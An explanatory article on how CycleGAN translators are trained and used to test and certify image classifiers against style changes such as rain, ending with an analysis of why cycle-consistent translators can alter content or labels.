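# CycleGAN style translation for testing and certifying image classifiers

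## Style changes, robustness tests and certificates

CycleGAN is a method for training neural networks to turn images of one kind into images of another, such as a clear road into a rainy one or a photograph into a painting. It learns from two collections of images with no matching pairs, so nobody has to photograph the same street in both kinds of weather. Software testers soon adopted such translators, which make it easy to check, for example, whether a network that recognises a lorry in sunshine also recognises it in rain. Translated images have also been used in formal certification since 2023, when Yuan, Wang and Su published *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*. In formal certification, a computer proves that a network's prediction stays the same over a whole range of style change.

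### Images, labels and styles

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. The driving scenes in the work of Yuan and colleagues are colour pictures of 256 by 128 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so a picture has 98,304 values and is a single point x in a space with 98,304 dimensions. A classifier h assigns each point in that space one label from a list. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes the usual construction, in which the network computes a score for every label and h(x) is the label with the highest score. Networks that steer cars work the same way until the last step, where they output an angle instead of a label.

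A domain is a collection of images that share a look, such as clear-weather road scenes or Monet's paintings. Content is whatever must stay fixed for the label to remain right, and style is the appearance that may change. The distinction depends on the task, so wet asphalt is style for a network that classifies road signs but content for one that estimates braking distance.

Most research on robustness deals with changes to an image x that can be written as a formula. Bounded noise changes each pixel value by at most some ε, often 8/255, or about three per cent of the full range. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel value. Rotation by an angle δ moves the pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, to (i cos δ − j sin δ, i sin δ + j cos δ), and interpolation then fills the pixel grid. Rotation is harder to analyse than noise because the pixel values do not change in proportion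 to the angle. Still, in each case the formula determines exactly which images count as changed versions of x.

The effects of rain or a painter's brushwork on an image are hard to write as a formula. Rain darkens the sky, makes the road shine and leaves drops on the lens, and these effects depend on what is in the scene and how far away it is. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) still lists weather among the changes that lack a tractable closed-form description.

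### Weather written by hand

Before testers had image-translation networks, they approximated weather effects by hand. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three steering networks from a public competition run by the online school Udacity on clear-weather footage, with fog and rain added by stacking Adobe Photoshop filters. The altered frames had no recorded correct steering angles, so Tian and colleagues used a metamorphic test, which compares a network's outputs before and after a change that should not alter the answer. Fog and rain don't change the road's shape, so the correct angle for the clear frame should still be about right. They counted an error whenever the squared deviation of the network's output from that angle exceeded λ times the network's average squared error on the original footage.

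With λ = 5 they counted 4,448 errors under fog and 741 under rain. One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the fog errors. When the tolerance is raised to λ = 10, the totals fall to 2,801 and 63. The experiment therefore shows that the filters cause errors in these networks, but the number of errors depends partly on the tolerance the testers chose.

Tian and colleagues conceded that their filtered weather images might not be exactly reproducible in reality, because so much depends on details such as the position of the sun or the size and angle of the drops. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote more bluntly in *DeepRoad* that the fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain like a group of lines drawn over the scene, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. When a network makes a steering error on such an image, the tester cannot tell whether the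 fault lies in the network or in the image. Snow was even harder to simulate because the road and the trees beside it need different treatment, which simple image processing cannot provide, so Zhang and colleagues switched to a learned translator.

They judged the images by eye, but appearance does not consistently predict how well an artificial effect stands in for real conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene, on real bad-weather photographs and on clear photographs altered with a standard set of hand-written effects (a different set from DeepTest's). They then measured whether the networks that did well on the real photographs also did well on the altered ones. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, even though the artificial snow looks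 wrong to a person, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for artificial brightness against real night. A crude filter can thus be good enough to rank networks. A tester also needs to interpret individual failures, which Zhang and colleagues could not do, and a correlation across networks does not show whether any one failure is genuine.

### Generative adversarial networks

The learned alternative rests on the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Suppose the aim is to produce pictures of rainy roads. A generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image. A discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph of a rainy road. Training alternates between the two, which pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

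min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph and E is an average. A step for D adjusts its weights to push D(x) towards 1 on photographs and D(G(z)) towards 0 on generated images. A step for G adjusts its weights to raise D(G(z)). Early in training, G outputs smears, which D might score at 0.01. For any fixed G, the best possible D outputs p/(p + q), where p is how common an image is among the photographs and q is how common it is among the generated images. An image three times as common among the photographs as among the generated images gets 0.75, so training pushes G to produce more images of that kind. Training reaches equilibrium when the two distributions match and D outputs one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G and D to counterfeiters and police, who each improve under pressure from the other until the fakes are indistinguishable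 from real money.

The proof that this ends in a perfect match assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at each step. Real networks meet neither condition, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the objective, as a function of the networks' weights, does not have the shape that the classical convergence results require. A trained generator is therefore not guaranteed to reproduce the rainy domain.

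A generator becomes a translator when its input is a photograph from a domain X instead of random numbers, and its output is trained to pass for a member of a domain Y. From here on, G is a translator from X to Y. The training data can be unpaired, with no record of which image in X corresponds to which in Y, because D only tests whether an image belongs to Y. But D never receives the original photograph, so a translator that turned every clear street into a convincing rainy picture of a different street would do just as well. CycleGAN therefore adds a second translator, F, from Y back to X, and a penalty when the round trip fails to return the original image.

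### Tests and certificates

Write G(x, δ) for the image x translated at strength δ, where 0 means no change and 1 the full style. A test picks some strengths, perhaps 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, makes eleven images and checks that h gives them all the same label. If the label flips at δ = 0.62 and flips back at 0.67, the test passes anyway. A certificate is a proof of the general statement

h(G(x, δ)) = h(x) for every δ from 0 to δ_max

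and it leaves no gaps between sampled points. The proof usually goes through the scores. For each rival label, the verifier (the program that attempts the proof) looks for the smallest margin by which the score of the current label exceeds the rival's, anywhere in the set. If the smallest margin is positive for all rivals, the label cannot change. Li and colleagues describe the two activities as approaching the truth from opposite sides. Attacks and tests tend to overestimate robustness, since they can miss failures, and certificates tend to underestimate it, since a proof may fail for a network that is in fact robust.

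A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A program that tests a thousand style strengths and issues a certificate when all the labels agree is unsound, even if it rarely errs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entrant, SobolBox, that similarly estimates a network's range of outputs from samples. Its developer calls the resulting verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

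Many sound verifiers are incomplete, meaning that they fail to certify some true properties. For example, a toy network might have the margin 0.5 + a − b, where the neurons a and b both equal δ. The true margin is then always 0.5. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest sound methods, records only that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. It concludes that the margin could be as low as 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and does not issue a certificate. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, describe the method as fast but imprecise for this reason.

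Completeness is easiest to see in a piecewise linear network, which computes a linear function on each of finitely many regions of its input space. If the translator and classifier together form such a network, the plot of the margin against δ consists of straight segments that meet at corners. Suppose the margin is 0.4 at δ = 0, falls to 0.1 at the only corner, δ = 0.6, and rises to 0.3 at δ = 1. Each segment is lowest at one of its ends, so evaluating the margin at these three points is enough to show that it is positive at every strength from 0 to 1. If the margin at the corner were −0.1 instead, the verifier would return δ = 0.6 as a counterexample.

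This exactness takes a lot of computation for general sets of inputs. Complete verification of ReLU networks, the most common piecewise linear kind, is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. A path with a single parameter δ is a much easier case, which is part of its appeal. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the contest, on 60,000 queries about bounded noise on small images. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 ran out of time. Even when an algorithm is sound, its code can have bugs. Of the thirteen tools in the contest, eight had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

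If the label changes anywhere along a path of images, a yes-or-no certificate provides no further information. A quantitative certificate gives proved lower and upper bounds on the share of the path that keeps its label. In a small example from Mirman and colleagues, the classifier provably keeps its label on 0.6 of the path, while the last segment, which makes up the remaining 0.4, contains at least one point where the label changes. The share that keeps the label is therefore at least 0.6. Sampling a hundred points could give a similar figure, but it would be an estimate rather than a proved bound.

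Terms vary between papers, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) also notes. Mirman and colleagues call their bounds "probabilistic". Yuan and colleagues renamed them "quantitative", because a probabilistic certificate more often means a claim about all the images that holds with, say, 99.9 per cent confidence. Yuan and colleagues also use "false positive" for a robust network that fails to get a certificate, while Li and colleagues use it for a fragile network that gets one.

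### From translated rain to real rain

The certificate above applies to the classifier h and the translator G together, but a car maker wants to know how h performs in real rain. The certificate carries over to real rain only if G produces the intended style, keeps the label correct and covers the range of interest, and the proof does not establish any of these conditions.

If the generated style doesn't match the intended one, the result may still be valid, but for a different change, such as the smoke-like effect in DeepTest's fog images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) certifies classifiers against shifts learned by generative models. It acknowledges that the quality of the specification depends on how well the model captures the real shift, and proposes that people check the generated changes as part of verification.

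A translator that alters content does more damage. Suppose it paints out a pedestrian along with the sunshine. A network that stops reporting a pedestrian is then right, and the test records a failure. A network that goes on reporting one earns a certificate for being wrong. (Something similar happens without any fault in the translator if h mislabels the original photograph, since the certificate only promises that the label stays as it was.)

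Gaps in coverage are harder to notice. For a fixed photograph, G(x, δ) traces a single curve through those 98,304 dimensions, with one version of the rain at each strength. Real rain of the same intensity could fall in countless other ways. Yuan and colleagues say their method cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training images, and suggest that users retrain the generator on whatever is missing. Yang and colleagues think the need for enough training data on every such variation is what limits these methods in practice.

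One advantage of tests over certificates is that a person can look at the image behind each failure. Tian and colleagues reviewed the 6,339 errors that DeepTest had reported and discarded 130 as false alarms. A certificate covers more images than anyone could review, so even if the proof about h is rigorous, the claim that the images are all rainy and correctly labelled, and varied enough, has to rest on a sample.

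## How two translators are trained from unpaired images

CycleGAN's round-trip penalty is meant to keep G from swapping one street for another. Zhu, Park and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), also use the penalty because training on the adversarial loss alone often ended in mode collapse, where G turns every input into the same output. The idea comes from human translators, who sometimes check a French version of an English sentence by translating it back into English. Yi and colleagues (DualGAN) and Kim and colleagues (DiscoGAN) also published the idea for images in 2017, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *UniCycleFlow*.

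### The objective

Let X be clear road scenes and Y rainy ones. CycleGAN has four networks: the translators G (clear to rainy) and F (rainy to clear), a discriminator D_Y for rainy pictures and a discriminator D_X for clear ones. The adversarial loss for G and D_Y is the one from Goodfellow and colleagues, with a photograph x where the random numbers used to be:

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

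F and D_X have the same loss with the domains exchanged. The cycle consistency loss measures how far each round trip ends from its starting point:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two images, pixel value by pixel value. The first term is the forward cycle, from clear to rainy and back, and the second is the backward cycle. The full objective is

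L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc(G, F)

where the translators try to make L small and the discriminators try to make it large. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10 in all their experiments. They also tried a further adversarial loss in place of the L1 norm for comparing an image with its reconstruction, and saw no improvement.

CycleGAN's training replaces the logarithms with squares because this least-squares loss was more stable and gave better images. G now minimises (D_Y(G(x)) − 1)², and D_Y minimises (D_Y(y) − 1)² + D_Y(G(x))². The discriminator's output is then a score with a target of 1 for real images and 0 for translated ones, and it can fall outside the range 0 to 1.

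### One training step

Each step uses one image from each domain, drawn independently.

| Network | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| G | the clear photograph x, and later F(y) | the rainy version G(x), and the reconstruction G(F(y)) |
| F | the rainy photograph y, and later G(x) | the clear version F(y), and the reconstruction F(G(x)) |
| D_Y | the photograph y and a translated rainy picture | a realism score for each |
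| D_X | the photograph x and a translated clear picture | a realism score for each |

The order of the training steps is easiest to follow in the PyTorch code. Abubakar740 has posted a copy in *ReaLens / models /cycle_gan_model.py*, part of an application for extending the brightness range of photographs. The code first computes both translations and both reconstructions. It then freezes the discriminators, updates G and F together, and finally updates the discriminators.

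Suppose a picture has just three grey pixels, for the sky, the trees and the road, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Rain darkens the sky and makes the road shine. The step draws the clear photograph x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and an unrelated rainy photograph y = (0.5, 0.3, 0.5), and the half-trained translators return

G(x) = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), F(G(x)) = (0.8, 0.5, 0.35)

F(y) = (0.8, 0.4, 0.3), G(F(y)) = (0.56, 0.3, 0.47)

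D_Y gives G(x) a score of 0.4, and D_X gives F(y) a score of 0.7. The loss for the translators is then as follows. (The code averages the absolute differences over the pixels instead of adding them, so that λ has the same force for images of any size.)

| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss for G | (0.4 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| Adversarial loss for F | (0.7 − 1)² | 0.09 |
| Forward cycle | 10 × (0.1 + 0 + 0.05) / 3 | 0.50 |
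| Backward cycle | 10 × (0.06 + 0 + 0.03) / 3 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.25 |

The optimiser works out how this total depends on each weight in G and F, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. The discriminators are trained next. If D_Y scores the real rainy photograph at 0.9, its loss is half of (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4², or 0.085. If D_X scores the real clear photograph at 0.8, its loss is half of (0.8 − 1)² + 0.7², or 0.265. D_X has the larger loss because it scored a translated picture almost as high as a real one.

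Neither kind of loss is enough by itself, as we can see with the same numbers. If G and F simply returned their inputs, both cycle terms would be zero, but discriminators that had learned to recognise the unaltered pictures would score them near 0, and the adversarial terms would add up to about 2. The cycle loss, in turn, penalises mode collapse. If G outputs the convincing picture (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) for every input, and the clear domain also contains the photograph (0.7, 0.2, 0.5), F receives the same input for both clear photographs and so returns the same reconstruction. The two originals differ by 0.7 in total, so the forward cycle term averages at least 10 × 0.7 / 6, or about 1.17, per photograph.

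The toy step omits the image buffer. Adversarial training can oscillate, so Zhu and colleagues stored 50 earlier translations for each discriminator and trained it on a mixture of old and new ones. In Abubakar740's copy of the buffer code, *ReaLens / util /image_pool.py*, the discriminator gets the newest translation half the time. Otherwise it gets a random picture from the buffer, and the newest translation replaces that picture. With one image per step, a picture stays in the buffer for 100 steps on average. The buffer affects only the discriminators' updates, since G and F always learn from their current outputs.

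Zhu and colleagues trained from random weights for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate was 0.0002 for the first 100 epochs, then fell steadily to zero over the rest. They halved the discriminators' loss to make them learn more slowly than the translators. This probably made little difference, because their optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any constant factor in the loss.

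### Inside the translator and the discriminator

G and F have the same design, which Zhu and colleagues took from earlier work on fast style transfer. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the first layer computes 64 numbers at each position from the 7×7 neighbourhood around it, giving 64 channels that each hold one number per position. The next two layers each halve the width and height, leaving a 64 by 64 grid with 256 channels. Nine residual blocks then process this grid (six for pictures of 128 by 128), and the last layers turn it back into a full-size colour picture.

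A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its own input. If the correction is zero, the features pass through unchanged, so the network can easily keep a kerb or a lorry where it was and alter only its colour and texture. This suits changes of weather or painting style, but Zhu and colleagues suspect it is also why the method does badly when shapes have to change.

Instance normalization comes between these operations. For each picture and each channel, it subtracts the channel's mean over all positions and divides by its standard deviation. For example, the values (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.2, 0, 1.2), so the overall strength of a feature disappears and its pattern over the picture remains. Convolutions and ReLUs alone would make G a piecewise linear network, but dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the input is not piecewise linear. The standard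 translator also ends in a hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that keeps pixel values within range. An exact verifier for piecewise linear networks therefore cannot handle this translator without some modification.

G also receives no random numbers, so it produces only one rainy version of each photograph. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a translator needs some randomness to match the whole distribution of the target domain.

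The discriminator, a PatchGAN, separately scores overlapping patches of 70×70 pixels. It has five layers of 4×4 filters. In the version Zhou and colleagues describe, the first three layers move their filters two pixels at a time and the last two move them one at a time. The region that affects a single output score grows from 4 pixels across to 7, 16, 34 and finally 70 as it is traced back through the layers. A 256×256-pixel picture gets a 30×30 grid of scores, and the loss averages over all 900.

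This design needs fewer weights than a discriminator for whole images, and it works on pictures of any size. But each patch covers only about seven per cent of such a picture, which is enough to show wet asphalt, brushstrokes or the grain of a grey sky. No single score depends on whether the whole scene makes sense, for example whether shadows agree from one side of the road to the other. The discriminator therefore mostly pushes G to imitate the target domain's local texture and colour.

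### Small collections and stray sunsets

The collections were small. Zhu and colleagues used 400 works by Van Gogh, 526 by Cezanne, 1,073 by Monet and 563 Japanese ukiyo-e prints. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different counts for the painters and 1,433 for the prints.) For the seasons, they used 854 winter and 1,273 summer photographs of Yosemite, found on Flickr by tag and date. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, warn that adversarial training on few images often fails because the discriminator overfits. The patch design probably helps CycleGAN, since every painting supplies hundreds of overlapping examples of brushwork.

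The choice of training images matters as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues used only landscapes for Monet and only later, more recognisable works for Van Gogh. In their experiments, "Van Gogh's style" therefore means whatever distinguishes those 400 paintings from landscape photographs downloaded from Flickr. If the two collections also differ in their usual subjects or time of day, the training objective has no term that separates those differences from style.

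Something like this happened with Monet. When Zhu and colleagues trained a translator from his paintings to photographs, it often turned daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. The sunsets looked like real photographs, so the adversarial loss was low, and the return translator could undo the change of tint, so the cycle loss was low too. They added an identity loss:

L_identity(G, F) = E[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E[‖F(x) − x‖₁]

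The identity loss penalises G for changing an image that already belongs to its target domain. For example, a translator from paintings to photographs that reddens every blue sky would be penalised for also reddening real photographs taken at noon. The loss had a weight of half of λ, or 5. In the toy example, if G(y) = (0.44, 0.3, 0.5) and F(x) = (0.9, 0.38, 0.3), the terms for G and F are 5 × 0.06 / 3 = 0.1 and 5 × 0.12 / 3 = 0.2, and the translators' total rises from 1.25 to 1.55.

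The identity loss does not rule out the sunsets, because G could in principle redden paintings and leave photographs unchanged. The loss works to the extent that G treats a blue sky in a painting much like a blue sky in a photograph. Zhu and colleagues support it with example pictures, made from paintings in the training set, whose colours are visibly closer to the originals with the identity loss than without it. They used the loss only for the Monet task and for flower photographs, but Abubakar740's copy of the code switches it on by default. Anyone who reuses a CycleGAN translator for testing should therefore check which losses it was trained with.

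### What the 2017 experiments measured

Zhu and colleagues tested CycleGAN on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with label maps that mark each pixel as road, car, building and so on. They trained it on 2,975 images without using the pairing, then used the pairs as known answers for evaluation. They scored photo-to-label translation by comparing the output with the true map. For label-to-photo translation, they ran a ready-made segmentation network on the artificial photograph and checked whether it recovered the original labels.

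The table gives their results with parts of the objective removed. Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Class IoU measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, so that a small class such as traffic signs counts as much as road. The forward cycle here starts from the labels. The last row is pix2pix, an earlier method that trains on paired images.

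| Training loss | Photo to labels: accuracy | Photo to labels: IoU | Labels to photo: accuracy | Labels to photo: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle loss alone | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial + forward cycle | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial + backward cycle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Full CycleGAN | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
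| pix2pix (paired data) | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

In translating photos to labels, class IoU shows the full method's gain over the adversarial loss alone better than accuracy does. Class IoU more than doubles, from 0.07 to 0.16, while accuracy rises only from 0.53 to 0.58. The translator trained with only the adversarial loss had collapsed and produced the same label map for every photograph. A fixed label map can still get half the pixels right because streets resemble one another, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides.

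The labels-to-photo results give less support to the full objective. The forward cycle alone scored 0.55 for accuracy, compared with 0.52 for the full method, and was also slightly ahead on IoU. The differences are small and the tables have no error bars, but there is no sign that adding the backward cycle helps in this direction. It does help in the photo-to-labels direction, where the translator collapsed when trained with the forward cycle alone. Someone who needs only clear-to-rainy pictures could reasonably ask whether the backward cycle is worth including.

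Zhu and colleagues also ran a study with human viewers, on translation between street maps and aerial photographs. Each participant saw pairs of images, one real and one generated, and clicked on the one they thought was real. Twenty-five participants judged each method, and each completed ten practice pairs followed by 40 that counted. If the fakes were perfect, viewers would have to guess and would be fooled 50 per cent of the time. CycleGAN's aerial photographs fooled people in 26.8 per cent of trials and its maps in 23.2 per cent. None of the four other unpaired methods got above 2.6 per cent.

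The participants never saw the source image, so the study measured realism and did not test whether an aerial photograph showed the same streets as its map. For testing a classifier, this match matters more than realism. The reconstructions are weak evidence of a match. Even aerial photographs that were translated into much plainer maps and back stayed close to the originals, which is possible because a translator can encode the missing detail in the map as a signal too faint to see.

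Diffusion and flow models, which produce an image by gradually transforming noise or another image, have since replaced CycleGAN where image quality is the aim. Zhou and colleagues retrained CycleGAN alongside newer methods on ten tasks and compared them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. CycleGAN averaged 137.6, against 55.1 for their own flow model. The gap varied greatly by task. It was large for aerial photographs to maps (382.6 against 74.5) and for cats to dogs (158.7 against 37.6), but for summer to winter, the task closest to a change of weather, CycleGAN scored 81.3 and the flow model 81.5.

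The cycle and identity losses are now also used with newer networks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TReFT*, applied them to large pretrained image generators and measured their effect on horse-to-zebra translation. Adding both losses at the pixel level reduced the change in the image's layout from 7.6 to 3.7, measured using a vision network's features, while FID rose only from 37.9 to 40.9. This is clearer evidence for the losses than the Cityscapes table, although it does not separate their effects. The original recipe also remains in use, and *Where the Cost Falls* (2026) calls it a standard building block in applied pipelines.

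### Where the translations failed

CycleGAN often succeeded at changing colours and textures, but rarely at changing shapes. When trained to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes to the dogs. Weather such as rain and fog is a favourable case because it doesn't change the shapes in a street scene. Adding snow deep enough to bury the kerb would be more like turning dogs into cats, because it does change them.

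Another failure involved a photograph of a man on horseback, which the horse-to-zebra translator mishandled. It had trained on 939 pictures of wild horses and 1,177 of zebras, none of them with a rider. This is a problem for testing because unusual scenes are often the interesting ones. If the training photographs contain no overturned lorry, testers can't predict how the translator will handle one. Zhu and colleagues also found that, even on ordinary scenes, translations of training images often looked better than translations of new ones.

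On Cityscapes, the translator from photographs to labels sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. If the return translator swaps them back, it restores the original photograph, so the cycle loss stays low. Zhu and colleagues thought that resolving such ambiguities might require some labelled examples.

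## What cycle consistency guarantees and what it leaves open

On Cityscapes, a translator could swap the labels for trees and buildings without raising its cycle loss. Similar label changes can happen with almost any pair of domains. Two translators can minimize both the adversarial and cycle losses and still change the label of every image, because neither loss involves a label.

### What zero loss implies

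The minimum of the usual adversarial loss is not zero, so *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) replaces it with a divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero exactly when they are equal. If the total loss is then zero, the translated photographs G(x) have the same distribution as the rainy domain, and the translations F(y) have the same distribution as the clear one. Also, F(G(x)) = x and G(F(y)) = y for all images except perhaps a set of probability zero, so each translator is the inverse of the other.

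Under these conditions, G cannot turn every photograph into the same rainy picture or leave out any kind of rainy picture that has a positive share of the domain. But G can still change an image's class. Suppose that each domain is half lorries and half buses, and that G turns every clear lorry into a rainy bus and every clear bus into a rainy lorry, while F reverses this. The output is still half lorries and half buses, so D_Y can do no better than chance. Every round trip ends where it started, so the cycle loss is zero, even though every translated image has the wrong label.

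If each domain consisted of ten equally common images, any one-to-one pairing between them would have zero loss. There are 3,628,800 such pairings, and only one matches every clear scene with its own rainy version.

### Reshuffling a domain

A measure-preserving automorphism m is an invertible reshuffling of a domain that leaves its overall distribution unchanged. In the example above, m turns clear lorries into clear buses and vice versa. Take any pair (G, F) with zero loss and build a new pair from it:

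G′ = G∘m and F′ = m⁻¹∘F

Here G∘m means "apply m, then G". Since m(x) has the same distribution as x, G(m(x)) has the same distribution as G(x), which is that of the rainy domain. F(y) has the distribution of the clear domain, and m⁻¹ preserves it. Both adversarial losses therefore stay at zero. The round trips also work:

F′(G′(x)) = m⁻¹(F(G(m(x)))) = m⁻¹(m(x)) = x

G′(F′(y)) = G(m(m⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y

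Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse. For any two zero-loss pairs (G, F) and (G′, F′), exactly one automorphism, m = F∘G′, takes the first pair to the second. The zero-loss translators therefore correspond one to one with the automorphisms of the domain. If one of them preserves content, every automorphism other than the identity gives a different translator that also has zero loss.

Suppose, for example, that only the distance to the car ahead varies between pictures, and that it is normally distributed with mean μ = 30 metres in both domains. The intended translator G adds rain and keeps the distance. The reflection m(x) = 2μ − x = 60 − x leaves the distribution unchanged, because a normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. G∘m therefore turns a clear picture of a car 22 metres ahead into a rainy picture of a car 38 metres ahead, and the return translator restores the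 22 metres. If the network under test decides when to brake, the translated picture has the wrong label.

Symmetry makes this example easy but isn't necessary. For a single number with any continuous distribution, m can exchange the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th and so on. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves that a continuous reshuffling other than the identity exists whenever the domain is simply connected (roughly, has no holes) and its probability density is continuous and positive throughout. With two or more dimensions, there are infinitely many exact solutions. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) constructs them by transforming the first domain into a round Gaussian cloud, rotating the cloud by any angle, and transforming the result into the second domain.

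Making the cycle exact does not make the translation unique. Grover, Chute and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this in *AlignFlow*, where they built their translators from invertible networks, so that every round trip is exact and training needs no cycle loss.

Neural networks can learn these reshufflings. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as both domains. The natural solution is to return each digit unchanged. They ran a separate classifier on the outputs and found that the translators had instead learned something close to a permutation of the digits, for example swapping 2s and 6s. Their translator squeezed each image through a fully connected layer and had no connections that carried the input's details past it, which probably made a permutation easier to learn than with the standard translator.

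### How much an identity loss helps

Moriakov and colleagues also studied what happens when training includes an identity loss. In their formula, this loss is α(E[‖G(x) − x‖] + E[‖F(y) − y‖]), where α is its weight. Zhu and colleagues' version penalises G for changing pictures that are already rainy, whereas this one penalises G for changing the clear pictures it is supposed to translate. The bound is

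L(G∘m, m⁻¹∘F) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(G, F) + 2α E[‖m(x) − x‖]

where L is the total loss including the identity term, and C is the largest factor by which m⁻¹ stretches the distance between two images. If the adversarial and cycle losses of G and F are exactly zero, the factor max(C, 1) is unnecessary, as the triangle inequality shows. A reshuffling that moves images only slightly therefore adds little to the loss.

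Suppose that the intended translator changes pixel values by 0.1 on average in each direction, and that α is 5. Its identity loss is then 5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1. Let m exchange pictures that contain a pedestrian with otherwise identical pictures that don't, and suppose that both kinds are equally common. If the pedestrian covers one per cent of the picture and m changes those pixels by 0.3, the average change over the whole picture is 0.003. The wrong translator, which combines the intended one with m, therefore has a loss of at most 1.03, so the identity loss barely penalizes adding or removing a pedestrian.

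An identity loss of this kind can help when the domains already look alike and changing the content would alter many more pixels than changing the style. For very different domains, such as two types of medical scan, Moriakov and colleagues point out that the identity loss's weight has to be small or the network won't translate properly. Their bound is also an upper limit, so it can show that a wrong translator has a low loss but not that it has a high one.

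They tested one reshuffling, mirroring, directly on brain scans from the BRATS2015 collection. A brain is roughly symmetric, so mirroring the scans should leave their distribution almost unchanged. T1 and Flair are two MRI scanner settings that bring out different tissue. The table shows the test loss of four trained models and the accuracy of their translations from T1 to Flair, before and after mirroring the outputs. Accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which is higher when the output is closer to the true scan.

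| Identity weight | Loss | Loss, mirrored | PSNR | PSNR, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, mirroring the outputs raises the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, even though the 8.4-decibel drop means the squared error is about seven times as large. With an identity loss weight of 10, the mirrored outputs have five times the loss of the originals. The identity loss separates the right orientation from the wrong one, but it barely improves the translations, which stay between 23.8 and 24.6 decibels.

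### When the class shares differ

The content-preserving map has so far at least tied for the lowest loss, but it no longer does if the classes have different shares in the two domains. Suppose class A makes up 50 per cent of the source images and 80 per cent of the target images. A perfect match requires 80 per cent of the translations to belong to class A. At most 50 per cent can come from images already in class A, so G must change the class of at least 30 per cent of all source images, or 60 per cent of those in the other class. With more than two classes, the minimum share of images that must change class is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares in the two domains.

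Such differences are likely in road scenes because people behave differently in bad weather. If 10 per cent of the clear pictures and 4 per cent of the rainy ones contain a pedestrian, a translator whose output perfectly matches the rainy pictures must remove the pedestrians from at least 6 per cent of the clear pictures, or 60 per cent of those that had any. Real training never reaches a perfect match, but the adversarial loss pushes towards one.

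Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, produced this effect deliberately. They took 1,700 slices of synthetic brain scans, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained eleven CycleGANs to translate Flair scans into T1 scans. Half the source images were always healthy, while the share of target images with tumours rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The model trained only on healthy T1 scans erased tumours, and the model trained only on T1 scans with tumours added them to healthy brains. Between these extremes, a separate classifier diagnosed tumours in more of the translated test scans as the share of target images with tumours rose.

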